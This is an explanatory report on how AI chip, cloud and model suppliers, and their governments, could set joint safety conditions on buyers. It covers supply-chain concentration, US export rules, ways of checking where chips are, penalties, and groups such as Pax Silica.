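# Joint safety conditions set by AI chip, compute and model suppliers

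## What does it mean for AI suppliers to set safety conditions together?

Advanced AI depends on goods that only a few companies sell. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a developer must buy or rent in someone else's data centre. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Businesses that want to use the finished model need access from its developer. Each of these sellers can set a condition of supply, which is something a buyer must do or promise, before and after the sale, to get the goods. Examples include a security standard, a round of testing or a ban on some uses. Joint safety conditions are conditions of supply that several suppliers have agreed to impose. Governments can also create them by agreeing on which exports they will license.

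### Ten cloud suppliers

Suppose ten companies rent out AI chips in large numbers. Three of them agree to rent more than 10,000 chips only to customers who pass a safety audit. The other seven keep renting to anyone who pays.

The case is invented, but the threshold is plausible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses a price of about $5.60 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, on a long cloud contract. At that rate, 10,000 of them would cost roughly $40 million a month. Almost no ordinary customer would order that many, but it is a small order for a leading developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

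The three companies form a supplier group, which is a set of sellers who agree on rules for selling the same kind of good. The audit is their joint condition. If they also decide who else may join, they are a closed group.

If one member refuses a customer that failed an audit, nothing in the agreement so far stops another member from reading the same audit report more generously and making the sale. Under a no-undercut rule, each member promises not to make a sale that another member has refused on safety grounds, at least without consulting that member first.

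Outsiders are everyone the group affects who has no say in it. They include customers, whether or not they meet the condition, the seven other suppliers, and any country whose firms depend on rented chips. The seven are also outside suppliers, because they sell a substitute without the condition. A refused customer will probably try one of them next. If that fails, it might get chips from an approved customer, which is diversion.

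How much the group can achieve depends heavily on which three companies are in it. In the real cloud market, Amazon had 26% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so a group of those three would cover 61% of the market. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), citing the same firm, gives SpaceX/xAI 3% and the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer Anthropic 2% each, so a group of these three would cover 7%. Either group would count as "three of ten". The shares are only a rough guide to AI chips, since AI-specific services make up about a third of cloud revenue. Even the larger group would leave 39% of the market outside, and a customer it refused would need only one outside supplier with spare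 chips.

### Three arrangements that look alike

A safety condition is joint when suppliers agree with each other to impose it. Any company can also set its own terms of sale. Amazon, for example, could require a safety audit of its large customers without consulting other suppliers, and Microsoft could respond by requiring nothing and taking the customers who left. If Microsoft instead decided on its own to require the same audit, the two companies would have matching conditions but not a joint one. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether suppliers made an agreement or one imitated the other.

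An agreement among AI companies to slow their own work is also different. For example, developers might promise one another not to train any model above a certain size for a year. Each company gives up something it would otherwise have done, and no customer has to pass an audit.

A simple way to sort these cases is by whose conduct the promise restricts, but some fit more than one category because the same company can both supply compute and train models. Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google also trains leading models through Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. If Google and Amazon jointly required an audit of everyone who rents 10,000 chips, the rule would bind Anthropic but not DeepMind, unless the two suppliers chose to apply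 it to themselves. In that case, the joint condition on buyers would also include some self-restraint.

### Down the supply chain

Cloud companies come near the end of a long chain of suppliers, and the number of sellers changes a good deal along the way.

The AI supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each costs about $400 million, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the commercial data provider WireScreen.

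Most AI chip companies own no factories and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC. Counterpoint Research estimated that TSMC held 75% of the world's contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026 (Lahiri, 2026, *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). Samsung had about 6.4% and China's SMIC about 5%. TrendForce, a rival research firm, put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter (The Tribune, 2026, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). Both estimates include chips for phones, cars and other products. For the most advanced AI chips alone, WireScreen estimates TSMC's share at about 90%.

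AI chips also need fast memory. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron together took 88% of revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, in the third quarter, and China's CXMT took 9%, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet mass-produce the stacked, high-bandwidth DRAM that AI chips use, so the same three companies supply nearly all of it.

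Chip design is becoming less concentrated. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90%. For 2026, WireScreen gives it about 85% of AI accelerators, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives it about 70% of AI chips and predicts that share will fall as Google, Amazon and others design their own. Epoch AI now tracks flagship chips from six designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. But the new designs still depend on very few companies. Broadcom and Marvell hold about 95% of the market for helping customers design custom chips, and TSMC manufactures the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

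Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned a little over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute that they rent abroad. All five American companies except Meta are major cloud suppliers. But some smaller cloud companies are growing very fast, and TelecomTV names six that specialise in AI, including CoreWeave and Nebius. In the ten-supplier example, each of these could be one of the seven.

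The last step is the models, and the number of suppliers depends on which developers are included. Epoch AI follows five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts its map of the industry from 36 major model providers. Some of those providers offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the maker cannot later withdraw access.

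### Why concentration matters

A joint condition has force only if a refused buyer has no good alternative. Cen and colleagues say one reason to worry about concentration is that a few actors who hold a scarce input can set the terms of access to it and limit who enters the market. The same power would let suppliers insist on a safety audit.

Having few suppliers also makes an agreement easier to reach and monitor. Three suppliers form three pairs that must trust each other to keep their word, while ten suppliers form 45. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *A major new 19-author report argues that governing computing power*, a Cambridge summary of the work by Sastry and colleagues, says that agreements may be easier to reach with only a handful of companies.

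Sastry and colleagues argue that new compute suppliers cannot appear quickly and that buyers cannot copy compute. Both limits make the concentration of supply matter more. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer refused by ASML cannot just wait for a competitor to appear. Whoever physically holds a chip can also cut a user off from it, by unplugging it if necessary, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once its inventor has published it.

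Suppliers with the most leverage tend to know the least about the final use of their products, so the steps with the fewest suppliers are not automatically the best places for a safety condition. ASML can impose a condition on buyers of EUV machines without a partner because no other company sells them, and the effects would reach every company further down the chain. But ASML sells to chip factories and has little way of knowing which developer will eventually train a model on the chips, or how carefully. A cloud supplier knows its customer and can suspend service in the middle of a contract, but it has many more rivals.

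### Is the AI chain tighter than nuclear trade?

Many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield compares this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. The group's list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and Belfield writes that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

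Sastry and colleagues cite a 2019 work by Doyle for the nuclear range. They made a more modest claim about AI, that "some steps" have a single company. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence likewise gives 1 to 3 companies for some steps. Readers can check the current figures to see whether "some" or "many" is more accurate.

| Step | Main suppliers in 2025–26 | 1 to 3 companies? |
|---|---|---|
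| EUV machines | ASML | Yes |
| Making the most advanced AI chips | TSMC, with about 90% | Yes, for most purposes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | Yes |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, with 70–85%; at least five others | No |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 61%; many others | No |
| Models | Five or so leading developers; dozens of others | No |

"Some" is more accurate, because Belfield's range holds for the manufacturing half of the supply chain but not for the half that deals with AI developers and their customers. The ten-supplier example belongs to that second half.

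The comparison is also inexact. The nuclear figure is a count of manufacturers, apparently including small ones, while the AI figure seems to leave small companies out. Contract chipmaking as a whole has more than ten firms, since the top ten account for 96.5% of sales in the TrendForce data that The Tribune carried. A count also doesn't show how sales are divided, and six makers may be easier to organise than three of equal size if one of the six sells nine-tenths of the goods. Belfield's broader point still holds, because a buyer of advanced AI chips depends on very few factories, but the numbers alone are weak evidence.

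### Licences and contracts

Belfield's proposals rely on governments. Developers would get the newest chips only if they took part in a regulatory scheme, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified scheme could not import advanced chips at all. In the ten-supplier example, the home governments of the three cloud companies would refuse permission for large foreign rentals unless the customer had passed the audit. The customer would face the same demand as before, but from a group of governments instead of a group of suppliers.

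Governments act through licences: the law requires a permit for certain exports, which officials grant or refuse. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American rules can require a licence for a listed product, a named buyer, a particular use or the services of American citizens and firms. The rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology. Even so, the United States needed other governments to act on chipmaking machines. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced equipment that it had not previously controlled, and Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment. CSIS refers to a reported deal among the three governments, which would make them a supplier group even though none of them makes the machines.

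A single government can also produce much the same result for buyers. The United States bars Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, as Tom's Hardware notes, so all three turn away the same customers without having to agree with one another.

Companies set safety conditions through contracts. A cloud supplier can require an audit in its rental agreement and suspend service if the customer breaks the terms, but it cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Its conditions can apply to customers in its own country, whom export licences mostly do not cover, and it can agree on conditions with suppliers elsewhere without waiting for their governments. Competition law mainly affects conditions that companies set together, because it restricts agreements between rival businesses about whom they will serve and on what terms. A government that refuses an export licence is using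 public power, and an exporter that obeys has not made an agreement with its rivals.

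## What can buyers be asked to accept, and how is it checked?

A safety condition is of little use if the supplier can't tell whether the buyer is keeping it, or can't act if the buyer breaks it. A sale with conditions therefore has five steps. The supplier decides which goods the condition covers, vets the buyer, obtains promises, checks that the buyer keeps them and punishes any breach.

The most detailed terms so far come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The US wrote these terms alone, but a group of suppliers setting joint conditions would have to settle the same details.

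| BIS rule | Main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Licences for AI chips worldwide, on terms that depend on the country | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Chip sales to China, January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for some chips | Took effect on 15 January 2026 |
| Draft of March 2026 | Duties that grow with the number of chips | Withdrawn on 13 March 2026 |
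| Remote access, November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent to Chinese companies, among others | Took effect on 19 November 2026 |

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Framework, but BIS told its staff that month not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Framework's terms are the most complete set any government has written for AI chips, but nobody knows how well they would have worked.

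Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American server maker and plans to rent half of them to a developer whose parent company is Chinese.

### Choosing the goods

BIS scores each chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP). Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s, which works out to roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. The 1,000 chips for the Chinese-owned developer would total about 16 million TPP, so the server maker would need a licence.

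Dividing the developer's work between two buildings would not help the Malaysian company stay under the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The choice of limit is a matter of judgement. The Diffusion Framework let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the November limit notably low and expects more companies to reach it. The March 2026 draft set several limits. According to press reports collected in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would have faced the lightest rules. Larger orders would probably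 have needed prior approval, and an order of more than 200,000 for one company would have needed security assurances from the buyer's government.

Any limit based on size will miss some dangerous buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

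The January 2026 rule instead sets limits on each chip's performance. BIS now reviews exports to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. It still refuses exports of more powerful chips by default.

Models are harder to sort. The Framework covered the weights (trained parameters) of closed models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed, the 10,000 chips in the ten-supplier example would take about 290 days to reach the threshold.

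BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published from its control on weights. It also exempted any closed model that took less computation than matching the best published model would, so each stronger open-weight model could have freed some closed models from control. BIS removed the control in November 2026, and access to models now depends largely on the developers' own terms.

### Vetting the buyer

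Sorting buyers by country is quick. The Framework (BIS, 2025) let companies from 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, receive chips after signing a certificate. Companies from arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Most other countries, including Malaysia, had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could raise its country's ceiling to as much as twice that amount by giving assurances to the United States.

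One can infer little about a buyer from its country, so the Framework also let individual companies earn "validated end user" status. BIS would examine their owners, military ties and record on security and export law. An approved company could have installed the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025, rising to about 316,000 in 2027. Companies outside the allied group would also have needed an arrangement between their government and the United States.

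The November 2026 rule brings back some sorting by country. American suppliers already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS has now added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

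Sellers also do their own vetting, known as "know your customer" checks. A thorough check covers the buyer's owners, directors, sites and intended use, and compares the names with government lists of restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective, because a determined buyer can hide behind shell companies missing from the databases. The sales chain makes this worse, because while Nvidia sells some chips directly, others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Sellers further up the chain are liable for a later resale only if they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

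In the Malaysian case, the risk comes from the buyer's customer, so checking the buyer isn't enough. The November rule requires the server maker to get information about how the data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the server maker knew of the forbidden use.

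A cloud supplier can repeat the checks throughout the contract. A model developer can also repeatedly check an account holder, but can less easily check the people who use a product the account holder has built on the model.

### Obtaining promises

Under the Framework, buyers in allied countries promised not to pass chips to prohibited users or rent them to companies from outside the allied group for training controlled models.

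Validated end users had much longer lists of duties. An outside assessor had to certify their data centres every year against a demanding US government security standard. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to vet staff, detect tampering and plan for attempts to seize the chips. They had to report theft or loss in transit within 30 days and account for their chips twice a year.

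The companies also had to keep the weights of controlled models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave over any connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. These duties protected models from theft while letting paying customers keep using them.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires the exporter to show that its Chinese buyer has adequate physical security and screens the people who use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Several other conditions protect American customers. Exports may not delay their orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half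 of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States.

Other promises are commercial. In July 2026, BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) notes that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match what it builds for AI at home with investment in the United States. The March draft reportedly included a similar demand for the largest orders.

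These terms cover who has the chips, where the chips are, what they are for and how well the owner guards them. None requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to run it safely. A supplier group that wanted a safety audit could borrow the security terms but would have to write the rest itself.

### Checking

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to check on exported chips, all of which they think BIS or exporters could introduce within about a year. Their ratings are based on their own judgement, not tests. The table lists five of the ten and adds metering inside the chip, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses.

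| Method | What it can show | Cost | Does it work yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The right chips are in the building | High, with travel and staff | Yes, but people have faked the evidence |
| Live video tour | The same, from a distance | Lower | Similar methods exist in other fields |
| Random return request | A chosen chip was in the right country | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Nobody has introduced it |
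| Signal-delay check | A chip is near a known server | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Basic prototype; Nvidia is building its own |
| Cloud usage audit | How much compute each customer received | Access to private records | The records exist, but the audits do not |
| Metering inside the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Years of development | No working prototype |

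The signal-delay check is the best-known location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies, proving its identity with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, that would show the chip was not in China.

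Ordinary internet connections add delay, which the check has to allow for. A buyer with a fast private line could exploit that allowance to make a distant chip look closer. A buyer could also blur the location by slowing the replies, or take control of the server. The check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the check highly because it is cheap and runs almost continuously. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

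But the check would not detect a problem in the Malaysian example, because the chips would be where they should be while the Chinese-owned developer used them over the internet.

Random return requests need no special technology. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A fairly small sample would catch large-scale diversion. If a buyer had diverted 10% of its chips, 22 random requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The burden would also be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

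On-site inspection is less reliable than it sounds. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers set up non-working replicas of the missing servers for inspectors, with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could detect such replicas by switching on a sample of the chips and verifying their identities electronically.

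BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for carrying out all these checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor known for strictness could lose business. The January 2026 rule addresses this conflict of interest for one narrow task, testing chip performance. Before chips leave for China, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample, but the test does not assess the buyer.

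With rented compute, the supplier can check its own records. It can estimate how much computation a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which such software was 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Model developers can keep logs too, and the Framework required validated end users to record outside use of models and fine-tuning.

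Hardware guarantees would build the check, and perhaps the penalty, into the chip. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip could each count down a usage allowance and stop working without a new licence. They would take up less than 1% of an H100.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down.
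- Chip makers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because the counters were made for finding faults.

Ansari cites an estimate that such systems would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A supplier group that started today would have to rely on other methods until at least about 2032.

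These gaps also make chip smuggling hard to measure. No central register records who owns exported chips, and BIS's shipping records don't show what is in a building today. Any total therefore has to be inferred, and import figures are a poor basis for it because they don't separate chips that are later smuggled from chips that stay in local data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in the region were renting compute to Chinese companies, apparently legally, and some chips probably went on to China as well.

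### Punishing a breach

After a supplier delivers a chip, most of its remaining power comes from control over the buyer's next order. BIS could have cancelled a validated end user's status under the Framework, and it can still refuse licences. It can also put a company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need special licences to deal with that company.

BIS can also fine people, but its recent large penalties have been against sellers. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines worth about $126 million to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. Bosch sold sensors and software worth $72 million to Huawei over four years, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay about half that amount. Such penalties give other suppliers a reason to be careful, but they come years later and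 don't recover the goods.

A cloud supplier can suspend a customer's account the same day. That stops further training, but the customer keeps any finished model they have already downloaded. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because the customer never receives the weights. If the weights are open or stolen, the developer has no account to close.

The November 2026 rule is meant to give BIS some of this continuing control over chips. If a data centre starts using its chips for a forbidden purpose, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the data centre had no part in importing them. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to the restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

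It is not clear that BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill. A cloud supplier's contractual right to suspend a customer is more secure, because it doesn't depend on how a court reads export law.

### The next supplier

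Suppose all ten cloud suppliers from the earlier example want to turn away reckless customers, but each decides alone and spots them nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same reckless customer is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reckless customer that keeps applying until it has tried all ten will therefore find one to serve it about two times out of three.

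A shared list of refused buyers would at least warn the next supplier they approach. For the list to work, members need to agree on who counts as the same buyer. Until September 2025, BIS's Entity List covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary. BIS then extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Within weeks, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended that change until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

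Members also need to count chips in the same way. If three suppliers each require an audit above 10,000 chips, a customer can rent 9,000 from each and have 27,000 without any audit. To prevent this, the Framework added up shipments from all exporters to the same buyer. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit, and exporters had to send copies of the certificates to BIS. Private suppliers see only their own sales. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, though competition law limits what rivals can tell each other about customers. The unit matters as well, because 10,000 H100s are much less powerful than 10,000 GB300s.

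The no-undercut rule goes further than a list because when one member refuses a customer, the others must refuse it too. If all ten suppliers followed it strictly, the reckless customer would get chips only if the first supplier it approached made a mistake, which happens one time in ten.

The same rule makes wrongful refusals more serious. If each supplier mistakenly refuses one careful customer in ten, a refused customer can try another supplier in an uncoordinated market. Under a strict no-undercut rule, the first mistaken refusal would shut that customer out of all ten companies. A milder version would let a second member make the sale after asking the first why it refused. That would give careful customers another chance, but also reckless ones.

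## Which AI supplier groups exist, and what do they require of buyers?

The three cloud companies in the ten-supplier example have agreed to audit large customers but still have to decide how their group will run. Since 2023, real AI suppliers and their governments have made several agreements that cover parts of how such a group could work. Four questions help to compare them: who decides on membership, what members must do, whether buyers face a common condition, and what happens to a member that doesn't comply.

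### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China before its allies agreed to do the same. It could start alone because the rules listed 11 types of machine for which American technology had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. But Dutch and Japanese companies worked in closely related fields and might have developed replacements once their American competitors left the Chinese market. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

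The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. The three governments kept the terms secret, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely, but people who knew about the talks confirmed two of them to CSIS. One was that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for the main types in 2019. The Dutch government had stopped licensing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for China in 2019, so the understanding mattered most for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

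The other term banned "backfilling", so the Netherlands and Japan would stop their companies from selling China the kinds of machine that American companies could no longer sell there. This is close to a no-undercut rule, but it covers a whole category of goods and most of a country's industry rather than a single refused customer.

Buyers in China therefore face roughly the same condition from all three countries, at least if the Dutch and Japanese rules follow the American ones. The American rules depend partly on what a factory makes. Chipmakers label each generation of processor in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The United States set the limit for processors at 16 nanometres, with similar limits for memory. Officials would by default refuse any machine for the 14-nanometre factories of SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker, but its 28-nanometre factories could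 still buy general-purpose machines. A Chinese company could remain a customer by giving up advanced chips. A company from a trusted country could still apply for advanced machines for its factory in China, and officials would consider its technology, customers and compliance plans.

The three governments have not published a penalty for departing from their agreement, and their first serious problem was a delay in putting it into law. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes how Chinese companies rushed to buy older DUV machines before the Netherlands had changed its rules. Some of these machines needed no Dutch licence until September 2024. Chinese companies have since used the older machines to make more advanced chips than they could normally produce, by printing each layer in several passes. The members had agreed on what to restrict, but each had to write the restriction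 into its own law, so it did not take full effect until the slowest member had done so.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a much larger and looser group. The United States leads it, and it covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. It began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed a declaration, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the end of January 2026.

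Membership then grew quickly. Lrytas' *URM siūlo viceministrui T. Valiui suteikti įgaliojimus su JAV pasirašyti susitarimą* (2026), a Lithuanian news report of 10 June, listed 14 signatories besides the United States, including India, Sweden and the Philippines. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that ten more signed in the week of a Washington summit on 25 and 26 June, which would bring the total to 25. The European Union was one of the ten, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counted 26 signatories on 22 November.

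The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as reproduced by the Lithuanian government, places very few duties on the governments that sign it. Signatories "encourage" partnerships in areas ranging from software to minerals, and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, and the word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules. The declaration has no list of controlled goods and no procedure for vetting a buyer or expelling a member. Its closest reference to AI safety is a clause in which signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity.

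The declaration also has no rule about who may join, though not everyone who wants to take part is a member. Bahrain's ambassador signed a joint statement at the June summit, but Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* noted that Pax Silica had not formally admitted Bahrain. The US State Department hosts the summits and publishes the list of signatories, so it probably has the most say over admission, but how much say the other members have is unclear.

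The statement that Bahrain signed deals with AI regulation more directly than the declaration does. Representatives of 35 governments signed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they supported "pro-innovation regulation" and said they intended to "expand access to AI compute". A joint safety condition would deny compute to buyers who didn't meet it. The two aims can coexist if most buyers qualify, but the statement contains no support for such a condition.

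Pax Silica's practical projects are mainly about trade. At the June summit, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, presented PaxPass, an app to speed up shipments of goods that AI depends on, with $50 million of American funding. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) also reported plans for a zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. Governments seem to join for similar reasons. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that the country planned to sign, citing opportunities in minerals, semiconductors and defence, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

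Pax Silica also includes both sellers and buyers. One member, the United Arab Emirates, needs American permission to receive AI chips. In the 2023 understanding, by contrast, all three governments license companies that sell chipmaking machines.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today printed the full text.

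Most of it defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The definition also covers technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten economic or national security. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy supplies, communications and digital platforms.

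The signatories affirm that protecting all this is a "shared endeavor". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that they would work together to stop theft and smuggling, but the accord doesn't specify how. It names no products or hostile actors, and it again refers to the enforcement of "our respective policies". It doesn't require suppliers in Japan or South Korea to ask customers anything new. A later agreement could base safety conditions on the word "misuse", since a buyer can misuse a model without being a rival state, but the ten governments have not done so.

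The ten governments' only plan for further action is a set of working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and one on cooperation across the supply chain. Officials at the signing discussed what the groups could produce within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If the governments ever agree on common terms for buyers, these groups are the most likely place for it to happen.

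Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times and Helberg. On 22 November The Standard still counted ten signatories, and the four do not appear to have signed since.

The Netherlands has not signed, and its signature would matter more than most because it is home to ASML. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has not signed either. But the ten signatories include South Korea and the United States, the home governments of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Those two governments could therefore set a joint condition on that memory without waiting for the other eight.

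### Groups of AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Applicants must develop such models and show a commitment to safety. The member companies govern the Forum, so they can effectively decide who joins.

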